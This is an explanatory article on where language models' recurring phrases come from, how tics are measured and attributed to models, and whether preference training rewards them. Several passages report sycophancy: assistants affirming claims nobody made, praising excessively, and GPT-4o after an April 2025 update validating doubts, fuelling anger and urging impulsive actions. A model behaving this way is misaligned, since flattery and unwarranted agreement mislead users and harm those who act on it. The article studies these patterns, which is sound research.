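# Verbal tics in language models: where recurring phrases come from and what they show about training

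## What counts as a verbal tic, and how a model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use certain words and phrases far more often than people do. These habits are called verbal tics. They include single words, sentence patterns, and ways of opening or closing an answer, and they change from one generation of models to the next.

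"You're absolutely right" is probably the best known of the effusive openers. *Claude says "You're absolutely right!" about everything*, a summary of a bug report about Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, describes a user who typed "Yes please" and got "You're absolutely right!" in reply, although the user had made no claim. "Delve" is the standard example of an overused word. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) reports that "delves" appeared in biomedical abstracts that year 28 times as often as expected. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case, in which use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of the model GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward meant for one playful persona.

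### What makes a habit a tic

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review covering eight developers, defines a verbal tic as a "recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". To establish recurrence, an observer has to see the expression repeatedly, across comparable contexts or within one long conversation, so a single mention of a goblin is not enough. The weak tie to local need is harder to establish. A rough test is to delete the expression, or replace it with a plainer one, and ask what the reader has lost.

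Counting how often a word appears is not enough to show that it is a model's verbal tic. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million scientific abstracts for words that had become more common between 2020 and 2024, and found about 7,300 with a significant rise. Some of the largest increases were in words like "omicron" and "metaverse", which scientists used more because they had new things to write about. Juzek and Ward went down the list, setting such words aside, until they had 50 whose rise had no obvious explanation. Even these were not necessarily words that a model overuses. "Mash", for example, had become ten times as common, but ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. They therefore had ChatGPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts, compared these with the human originals, and kept only the words that the model used significantly more than the scientists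 had. This left 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate".

The comparison also has to match the genre. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, describes a preprint on epanorthosis, the rhetorical figure in which a writer makes a statement and immediately corrects it, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The preprint found early signs that models overuse the figure in some genres and underuse it in others. A single count across all of a model's writing could therefore look ordinary even if the model overuses the figure in one genre. Context matters for single words too. When OpenAI searched for other tic words like "goblin", it found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

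Wu and colleagues sort tics into seven kinds and ask a question about context for each. The table restates those questions as conditions under which the pattern would be useful.

| Kind | What recurs | When it earns its place |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical preference | Words such as "delve" or "intricate" | The word marks a distinction the sentence needs |
| Stock framing | Openings, summaries, invitations to continue | The frame helps the reader through this particular answer |
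| Rhetorical template | Formulaic contrasts, inflated significance, a fixed paragraph cadence | The structure moves the argument forward |
| Praise and validation | Routine approval of a question, plan or personal account | The praise is proportionate and the underlying claim has had a real assessment |
| Canned empathy | The same reassurance for different troubles | The reply takes up the particulars |
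| Local repetition | Clauses, explanations or dialogue that come round again | The repetition teaches or sums up |
| Excessive elaboration | Preambles, headings, caveats, restatements | The extra reading yields relevant information |

"Goblin" belongs with "delve" in the first row. "You're absolutely right" counts as praise, and also as stock framing when it opens nearly every reply.

### Hard cases

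Technical terms are the easiest to rule out as tics. A paper on virus variants repeats "omicron" because no other word will do. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing* reports that the excess vocabulary of the Covid years consisted almost entirely of content words such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", whereas that of 2024 consisted almost entirely of style words. Specialist-sounding language can still become a tic when the subject does not call for it. Wu and colleagues cite a thread on the Chinese forum V2EX in which users praised DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash for completing several technical tasks but criticized its coined expressions and convoluted prose.

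The deletion test works less well for polite formulas. "Happy to help" carries almost no information, so it would fail every time, but it serves a social purpose. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a paper on the forms of sycophancy, makes the related point that politeness can look like undue deference and still be beneficial. It seems fair to excuse a courtesy where a considerate person would offer one, and to count it as a tic when it appears in every turn of a long working session. The reply to "Yes please" fails even by this lenient standard, because it affirms a claim that nobody had made.

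One conversation is rarely enough to identify a verbal tic. If a user writes that a parent has died, a sentence of condolence is an appropriate reply. If the model uses the same sentence with users who failed an exam or missed a train, the sentence has little to do with any of the three situations, even though each use might seem acceptable on its own.

"Wait" is the hardest case because it seems to serve a purpose. Many recent models produce a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the final answer, and these traces are full of "Wait" and "Hmm". *Oops, Wait* (2026) classifies each "wait" by its position relative to the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the word tends to extend or reconsider the line of thought. After it, the word tends to introduce a check, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". Engineers also add the word deliberately to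 keep a model reasoning. Budget forcing, a technique that *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) includes among its baselines, appends "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" where the model would have stopped thinking.

However, *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that blocking models from generating reflection words made their reasoning more efficient and kept performance acceptable. The researchers took their list of words from 32 runs of the model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. So some instances of "Wait" mark a real turn in the reasoning, but many may be dispensable, which makes the word partly a tic. Wu and colleagues recommend annotating traces and final answers separately, because observers can infer little about the answer from a recurring opener in the trace.

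### Signature, style and sycophancy

People often confuse three other terms with "tic". A model signature is a set of tics distinctive enough to tell one model or model family from others. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) gives current examples: Claude makes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as human writers, Gemini uses intensifiers 13 times as often, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra states what things aren't at 12 times the human rate. A tic that all models shared would annoy readers just as much but wouldn't help tell the models apart. Signatures also go out of date quickly. Astra uses em dashes, once the most notorious sign of machine writing, 88% less often than human writers did before ChatGPT.

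Style is the overall manner of a text, including its sentence length, density, warmth and layout. Every model has a style, even in its default persona, which is the character it shows when no one has instructed it to adopt another. Users can also request a style, for example by selecting a playful persona. Playful prose is then what they asked for, but mentioning a goblin in every second answer is a tic within that style.

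Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts do not support. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word historically meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which presupposes a motive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) follows the now usual convention of treating sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, without assuming intent.

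Experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and divided the behavior by its target (the user's position, or the user as a person) and by whether it is explicit or implicit. Forty-four of the papers dealt with models openly giving in to users on checkable facts, while only one dealt with implicit deference to a user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they were split on whether a soothing tone or softened feedback counts. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a stricter definition with three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the response moves toward the cue, and independent judgment or needed correction suffers as a result. Under this definition, warmth alone is not sycophancy. Sycophancy can also occur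 without compliments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that after an April 2025 update, its model GPT-4o also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that separates sycophancy from stock phrasing. A user says they like a poem and asks whether the model does too. If the model would have judged the poem bad without that hint, the reply "I like the poem" is sycophantic, though no list of tics would catch it. Another reply begins "I can understand why you like the poem" and then says the poem has important flaws. If a model opened every disagreement that way, the phrase would be a tic, but the model would still be correcting the user.

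Common measures of sycophancy blur this distinction. Isley and colleagues took comments telling posters on a Reddit forum that they were in the wrong, and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite them to engage more with the poster's point of view. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases but still scored as substantially more sycophantic on a combination of four existing indicators, including validation and positivity. Counting phrases could lead to the same error.

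Praise poses the opposite problem, because the same words can be deserved or excessive. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) estimate how much praise a situation warrants from the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability, and count only praise beyond that amount. "Great job" is fine for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum but would be excessive for an engineer. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its responses to moral reasoning and 0.3% of its responses on chemistry. In an earlier study, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that flattering the user and echoing a user's false claim corresponded to separate directions in the internal activity of the models they studied, and that they could strengthen either with little effect on the other.

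### From predicting text to answering questions

Tics come from training, which happens in stages. In the first stage, developers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "This paper", it might give "examines" 6% and "delves" 0.1%. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Repeating this next-token prediction over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. If training has worked well, the base model should use "delve" about as often as comparable passages in its training text do.

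To generate text, software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, a process called sampling. Operators can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, two words with probabilities of 60% and 40% shift to 69% and 31%. Near zero, the software picks the more likely word almost every time. Sampling at a low temperature can therefore turn a slight preference for a word into a habit without changing the model.

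Post-training is all the training done after the base model is built. OpenAI says it starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate ideal responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a far smaller and more selective set of texts. If the example answers tend to open with a compliment, the model's answers will too. Humans write some of these examples and existing models write others, so a phrase can pass from one model to the next.

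Imitation needs a finished answer to copy, whereas people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. In the usual formulation the scores r relate to the raters' choices like this:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers are identical except that one contains a certain phrase, and raters choose that one 55% of the time, a reward model that has learned this preference exactly will score it 0.20 higher. This difference can arise even if no rater likes the phrase very much or notices it.

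In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, called rollouts, to a prompt. The training procedure scores them with reward signals, then makes the higher-scored answers more probable and the lower-scored ones less probable. When the scores are based on human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior.

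Left unchecked, this process can drag a model toward whatever happens to score well, including answers that exploit errors in the reward model. Many developers add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The model then trains to maximize its average reward minus β times its divergence from the starting model, where β sets how heavy the charge is. The ideal solution has a simple form:

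new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

The 0.20 advantage from before multiplies the odds of the answer with the phrase over the answer without it by about 7.4 when β is 0.1, and by about 1.2 when β is 1. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real training stops short of the ideal solution and reward models learn imperfectly. But they show how a preference that is barely noticeable among raters could become obvious in a model's output.

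*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as a more recent and increasingly popular alternative to RLHF. DPO trains the model directly on the pairs, without reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again limiting how far the model moves from the starting model. "Preference optimization" covers RLHF, DPO and similar methods.

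Juzek and Ward found no evidence that a model's architecture or the choice of algorithms explains its favorite words. Three candidates remain in serious contention:

- Preference optimization may make a phrase more frequent because raters, or models standing in for them, slightly favor answers that contain it.
- Mode collapse, a loss of variety in which a model concentrates on a few of the answers it could give, may turn a merely common expression into a nearly constant one.
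- A data feedback loop may carry a phrase from a model's output into the training data of the same model or a later one, which then produces it more often.

These causes can act together, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others. In OpenAI's account of the goblins, a reward made the word more common in rollouts, and rollouts were then used for supervised fine-tuning, which created a feedback loop.

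## How tics are measured and when they identify a model

To measure a verbal tic, a researcher counts how often an expression appears and compares that with a standard for how often it should appear. Researchers count differently and use different standards, which can affect whether a habit looks like a tic.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is response incidence, the share of a model's answers in which an expression appears at least once. Wu and colleagues define it separately for each model, language and subject area:

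I = n / N

N is the number of answers, and n is the number that contain the expression. If "You're absolutely right" appears in 30 of 200 answers, I is 15%. An answer that contains the expression five times still counts once.

Unwarranted incidence leaves out the answers in which every use had a good reason:

U = u / N

u is the number of answers in which human readers judge at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. In papers on virus variants, "omicron" could have an I of 90% and a U of zero.

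U comes closest to the definition of a tic, but it depends on judgments that people find hard to make consistently. In Boggia (2026), *Artificial Epanorthosis*, the preprint behind Dolan's article on that figure, two annotators read 206 Italian passages and had to separate real corrections of the form "not X but Y" from ordinary contrasts. They agreed 66% of the time, compared with about 48% expected by chance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They only had to judge whether a correction was present, which is arguably easier than judging whether it was warranted.

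*Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* (2025) reports that people's judgments of "slop", a common name for poor machine-written prose, are somewhat subjective, and that even capable models fail to identify it reliably.

The other two measures count every occurrence. The first is the number of occurrences per thousand words:

D = 1,000 × c / W

Here c is the number of occurrences and W is the total number of words. Dividing the model's figure by the figure for people who write comparable text gives the rate ratio:

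R = D(model) / D(human)

An R of 1 means the model uses the expression as often as people do. The ratio becomes unstable when people rarely use the expression. If a model uses a phrase 200 times and people use it twice in the same amount of text, R is 100, but one more human use would lower it to about 67. If people never use it, R has no finite value.

All four measures depend on what the counting software accepts as a match. A search for "delve" may not count "delving", and a search for "it's not X, it's Y" may miss the same construction written with a semicolon. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so researchers need a rule for dividing the text into words before they can calculate a rate per thousand words.

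### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Models A and B each answer the same 100 questions, and both often use the phrase "it's worth noting". Model A's answers average 200 words and model B's average 800. People who answer such questions use the phrase 0.25 times per thousand words.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Occurrences | 20 | 80 |
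| Answers with the phrase | 18 | 55 |
| Answers with at least one needless use | 12 | 40 |
| Response incidence (I) | 18% | 55% |
| Unwarranted incidence (U) | 12% | 40% |
| Occurrences per thousand words (D) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rate ratio (R) | 4 | 4 |

The two models use the phrase at the same rate per word. B's response incidence is three times as high because its answers are longer, so the phrase has more chances to appear in each one. The 55% is still a fair description of how often users of B will see the phrase in an answer, but it is weak evidence that B's training produced a stronger tic.

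Counting per thousand words has the opposite fault when an expression can occur only once per answer. Suppose both models open half their answers with "Great question". I is 50% for each, but D is 2.5 for A and only about 0.6 for B, because B writes much longer answers. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting answer length next to any count.

A difference in genre mix can make a phrase look like a tic even if the model doesn't overuse it in any genre. Suppose that people and a model both use "it's worth noting" once per thousand words in essays and 0.2 times per thousand words in how-to answers. If essays make up 80% of the model's text but 20% of the human text, the overall rate D is 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for people, so the ratio R is 2.3.

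If "You're absolutely right" appears forty times in one conversation, those uses are not independent, because each reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. Wu and colleagues therefore advise treating the conversation as the unit when estimating uncertainty. They also advise looking for candidate phrases in one sample and testing them in another, because a search through thousands of phrases for the most overused will pick up some that were frequent only by luck.

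### Thousands of tells

Graphite applied the rate ratio on a large scale in *AI Tells* (September 2026). Graphite is a search-marketing company, which Axios called an "SEO firm" in *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), so it has a commercial interest in how machine-written web pages read. However, Druck offers the list of tells and the articles for download, so anyone can repeat the count.

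To hold subject matter constant, Druck took 10,000 human articles and had nine models write on the same topics, which gave 90,000 machine-written articles. The human articles all predate ChatGPT, so they should contain little or no chatbot text. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that every model received one fixed prompt, with no instruction to imitate people or avoid known habits.

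Software then searched for words, short phrases and "frames", which are patterns with gaps of up to three words. Anything a model used at least twice as often as the human writers counted as a tell, provided it met a minimum frequency. Druck found nearly 13,000 tells, 65% of them unique to one model family. The newest models from three companies differed in the following ways.

| Model | Expressions it favors | Em dashes, compared with people | "Mannered prose" score, compared with people |
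|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | "rather than", "not simply" | Far fewer | 1.2 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | "single most", "less like a _ and more like" | About the same | About 2.5 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | "furthermore" and other formal transitions | Far fewer | About 2.5 times |

The last column is less reliable than the rest because Claude Opus 5, one of the models being compared, also did the scoring. Druck had it rate "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do, from 0 to 100 for 1,000 of the topics.

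One habit can account for several of the 13,000 entries. In an October update covering Claude Opus 5.5, Druck lists "this matters" (116 times the human rate), "why _ matters" (92 times) and "matters most" (12 times), which are all used to say that something is important. The cutoff also affects how many tells look unique to one family. If one family used a phrase 2.1 times as often as people and another used it 1.9 times as often, the phrase would count as a tell only for the first.

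The tells are only candidates for verbal tics, because Druck did not check whether each use was needed. Opus 5.5 writes "in practice" seven times as often as people do, but some of those sentences may well need the phrase.

A model can also be close to human writing overall and still have many tells. Druck compared the frequencies of all single words in each model's articles with those in the human articles, using a divergence score on which lower means more similar. Franzen gives the scores as 0.052 for Opus 5.5 and 0.109 for Astra. Yet Opus 5.5 had 2,548 tells, against around 3,700 for Astra. Common words make up most of a text, so a model can match people well on those and still differ from them in thousands of rarer expressions.

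### "Not X but Y" by genre

Graphite's articles belong to one broad genre, so they cannot show whether a model adjusts its habits to the genre. Boggia tested whether models adjust their use of corrective phrasing. The human texts came from seven genres and included Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and speeches by Lincoln and Jefferson. Three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) wrote the machine texts from neutral prompts that never mentioned corrections.

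A program counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y". Boggia calls the ratio of rates within a genre the Epanorthosis Index. The p-value in the table below estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise if the labels "human" and "model" were assigned at random.

| Genre | People, per 10,000 words | Claude models, per 10,000 words | Index | p-value |
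|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Encyclopedic prose | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The models overused the figure in speeches and underused it in informal answers, where human writers often qualify what they have just said. The excess in speeches came from the larger models. Opus made 46 corrections per 10,000 words and Sonnet 37, while Haiku, at 15, matched the human rate. Boggia also found that the models used fewer neutral connectives than people did, so the excess isn't explained by a general overuse of connecting words.

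These results are suggestive at best. Boggia ran seven tests without correcting for their number. If there were no real differences, seven independent tests would still have about a 30% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.007, and neither of the two notable results is close to that. The human speeches and essays are also a century or more old, so differences between people and models can't be separated from differences between periods. All three models come from one family, so the results can't be generalized to other models.

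The counting program is another weak point. Boggia checked the Italian version against the 206 annotated passages and found that only 45% of its hits were real corrections, and that it caught only 52% of the corrections in the passages. In model text, 82% of the hits were real, but in human text only 17% were, because people mostly use the same words for plain contrasts. The human rates may therefore be much too high.

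Nobody has measured the English program's precision, but a rough estimate is possible if we assume it equals the Italian program's and ignore the corrections that the program misses. The human rate in oratory would then fall from 14.9 to about 2.5 and the model rate from 33.5 to about 27, which would raise the index from 2.2 to about 11. In informal answers, the index would rise from 0.2 to about 0.8, and most of the apparent underuse would disappear. The table could therefore understate overuse in speeches and overstate underuse elsewhere.

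### Composite scores

Some benchmarks combine several counts into a single number. EQ-Bench, a public benchmark project, publishes a Slop Score for creative writing and essays. According to Wu and colleagues, it has three components: overused words, contrast constructions such as "not X but Y", and trigrams, which are sequences of three words. The general form of such a score is

S = w₁ × words + w₂ × contrasts + w₃ × trigrams

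where each w is the weight of that component. EQ-Bench publishes its weights, so a reader can work out why one model scores worse than another. Any choice of weights still involves judgment. If a new model drops "delve" but writes more contrasts, the weights determine whether its score goes up or down.

Composite scores also depend on the list of expressions they count, and such lists go out of date. Druck found that GPT-6 Astra uses well-known tells, such as "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than human writers. A score based only on those words would make Astra look less machine-like than people, even though its articles contain thousands of other tells. *Antislop*, a research project from the developer of the Slop Score, addresses this by automatically comparing each model's output with human writing and compiling a separate profile of the patterns that model overuses.

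Another composite, the Verbal Tic Index, should not be relied on. The April 2026 version of the paper by Wu and colleagues reported the index and a correlation of 0.87 between it and sycophancy. The October 2026 version is a literature review in which Wu and colleagues state that they collected no model responses and ran no participant study. They describe their proposals as a protocol for future work, not a validated index. The April figures are therefore not findings, and the correlation is not evidence that models with more tics are more sycophantic.

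### From tics to a signature

Many regular users believe they can recognize a model from its prose. A June 2026 blog post on slhck.info describes "Claudish", a nickname for Claude's writing style, and gives examples such as "Honest caveat: X" and "It's not X, it's Y". Identifying a model this way is risky. Druck found that corrective phrasing, like the second example, is characteristic of GPT-6 Astra, so a reader who attributes it to Claude may be wrong.

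A single tell is weak evidence even for the simpler question of whether a machine wrote a text. Suppose a person and a model are equally likely to have written an article, and it contains one rare phrase that the model uses twice as often as people do. The probability that the model wrote it rises from 50% to only about 67%. Ten such phrases would raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1 if they were independent. Real tells often occur together, so the evidence accumulates more slowly, but many weak tells can still identify a source when no single one could.

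Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how well a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, can identify which model wrote a text. They gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024 and trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The classifier was built on an existing language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and it learned to guess the source from those numbers. It was right about 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

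Given only the first token of an answer, the classifier identified the model correctly about half the time. ChatGPT often opened with "certainly" or "below is", while Claude tended to refer back to the prompt with phrases like "based on the text". These openings, which the previous section called stock framing, helped identify the model before it had said anything about the subject.

To find out what else the classifier was using, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

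| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words alone, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Chinese translations | 91.8% |
| Paraphrases | 91.4% |
| Formatting marks alone (headings, bold text, lists) | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Models can evidently be identified largely by their word choice, since accuracy remained high after the words were shuffled. A much simpler classifier, using only the frequencies of single words and word pairs, reached 85.5% accuracy. Many of its most useful clues were transitions and emphatic words, including "such as", "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

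The results for paraphrases and translations are harder to interpret, because high accuracy after rewriting does not by itself show that the models differ in content as well as wording. A paraphrase can keep much of the original vocabulary, and a translator may render a stock phrase the same way every time. Sun and colleagues take the results as a sign that the models also differ in content, which is plausible because the source could still be identified from summaries far more often than by chance.

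The classifier also picked up differences that readers wouldn't call tics. For example, Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models did. A set of tics can be enough to identify a model, but the classifier reached 97.1% accuracy with access to the whole text, including its layout and content.

### When identification fails

The classifier had to choose among five known candidates, so it will name one of them even if the true source is not on the list. When Sun and colleagues removed Grok from the training set and then gave the classifier Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. A confident attribution therefore means little unless there is good reason to think the list of candidates is complete. A classifier can still be accurate with a longer list, as one that chose among ten models reached 92.2%.

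Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier's accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. When Sun and colleagues varied only the sampling method for a single model, the classifier did barely better than chance. This suggests that a signature depends more on the trained model than on settings such as temperature.

Simple instructions do little to hide which model wrote a text. For four smaller open models, accuracy at identifying the model was 96.3% on ordinary answers, 93.0% when the prompt asked for at most 100 words, and 91.4% when it asked for plain text without formatting. Asking a model to imitate a particular writer may be more effective. The evidence for this comes from commercial detectors, which separate machine writing from human writing but don't identify which model wrote a text. In an evaluation by Graphite, three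 detectors missed on average between 0.07% and 1.97% of articles that models had written from short summaries. When the research group Epoch AI tested detectors on passages in which models imitated particular authors, Pangram and GPTZero, two of the detectors tested, missed about 10%. The two tests used different texts, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the detectors rely on a model's default style.

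A signature can also pass from one model to another. Sun and colleagues took two base models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and trained both on the same ChatGPT-generated conversations. Afterwards, a classifier could tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time. A signature may therefore point to the model that produced the training data rather than the one that wrote the text.

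One model name can refer to more than one version. Wu and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026 and replaced it under the same name three days later with a version that repeated itself less. Two researchers who tested MiMo-V2.6-Pro that week could have tested different versions. A useful record therefore includes the date, exact version, prompt and settings.

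Developers rank models using comparisons on voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, where users see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Sun and colleagues point out that someone who can recognize a model from its answers could vote for it every time and distort the rankings.

Sun and colleagues left open how training produces these signatures, but their comparison of base and post-trained models offers some clues. The four smaller models could be told apart with 87.3% accuracy as base models and 96.3% accuracy after post-training. Formatting marks alone identified the source of 38.5% of texts from the base models and 77.7% of answers from the post-trained ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The comparison is imperfect because the base models continued web text while the post-trained models answered chat prompts. Still, it suggests that models differ in wording before post-training,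 which then adds many of the formatting habits by which users recognize them.

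## Preference optimization: do raters reward the phrases?

The argument that preference optimization causes verbal tics rests on three premises. First, people who compare answers slightly favor those with certain features, such as a learned-sounding word or a friendly opening. Second, a reward model trained on their choices learns to score answers with those features higher. Third, training a language model to maximize that score turns a small advantage into a habit. Researchers have tested the premises separately, usually on different models and features. Wu and colleagues call preference training a plausible contributor to overused vocabulary but consider the exact mechanism unresolved.

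### Do raters prefer the words?

ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" probably arose at a later stage of training than its initial training on large amounts of text. OpenAI has not released that text, so Juzek and Ward checked sources it probably included. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in the abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for them, but only 3.2 times per million in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv, 0.5 in Wikipedia and 0.3 in PubMed, the biomedical database.

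Juzek and Ward found similar evidence in two versions of Meta's Llama 2. They ran human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them through the base model and the post-trained chat model, and measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The base model's entropy was nearly the same for the human abstracts (1.62) and the rewrites (1.63), but the chat model's was clearly lower for the rewrites (0.89) than for the human abstracts (1.05). Post-training had apparently moved Llama toward ChatGPT's style, although the measurement can't show that words like "delve" caused the difference in entropy.

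To test raters directly, they asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts. ChatGPT had written one abstract in each pair with at least three of the 21 overused words and the other with none. Overall, the raters showed no significant preference. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, an estimated 58% chose the abstract without the overused words. In the remaining pairs, just under 52% chose the abstract with them, which is indistinguishable from chance with roughly 300 ratings. The method also biased the test against the overused words, because an abstract reads badly when it has to include a word that doesn't fit the study, such as "surpasses".

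Juzek and Ward's 2025 follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a better design, comparing the base version of Llama 3.2 with the Instruct version, whose post-training included DPO. The researchers cut 9,853 abstracts from 2020 in half, had both models continue each first half, and counted the words in the continuations.

| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Increase |
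|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84-fold |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49-fold |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 33-fold |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29-fold |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27-fold |

A rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole Base sample, so the figure for "nuanced" is very imprecise. "Underscore" started from about ten uses, so its rise is more reliable. "Radar" reflects topic rather than style, because several of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct stayed on topic while Base did not. Still, Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

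For the rating test, Juzek and Ward needed pairs of texts that differed in these words and in little else. They had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords, then discarded versions that were too long or too short or that contained any of the 21 notorious words. They gave each remaining version a score that rose with every word Instruct favors over Base. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of about the same length. The model had written both without instructions about vocabulary, so no words were forced in where they didn't belong.

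AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries there where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favored the version with more of Instruct's words. By a simple chi-square test, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The hypothesis predicts a gap this small, but the small size also makes the result fragile. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 recruits (46.8%), 158 of them for failing attention checks. These exclusions make sense if the aim is to learn what careful readers like. But one of their explanations is that raters who skim unfamiliar text treat certain words as a quick sign of quality, and the exclusions may have removed the people who do this most.

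The chi-square test also treats every rating as independent, although each remaining person gave about 19 ratings and all the ratings concern the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward fitted a second statistical model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its reported significance test compares 52.4% with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 56%, which includes an even split.

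The raters also disliked "nuanced", the word that had risen most. When the word-rich version contained it, they chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. This is the opposite of what we'd expect if Instruct had learned to use the word from ratings. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out to participants, as "delve" had in the earlier study. The people whose comparisons trained Llama may not have been suspicious of the word, but nobody can check this without their ratings.

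Raters turning against overused words could also help explain why tics change between model generations. When Juzek and Ward repeated their abstract-writing task with GPT-4o mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. They list raters' reactions to overuse as one possible cause, alongside deliberate changes by OpenAI and artifacts of their method.

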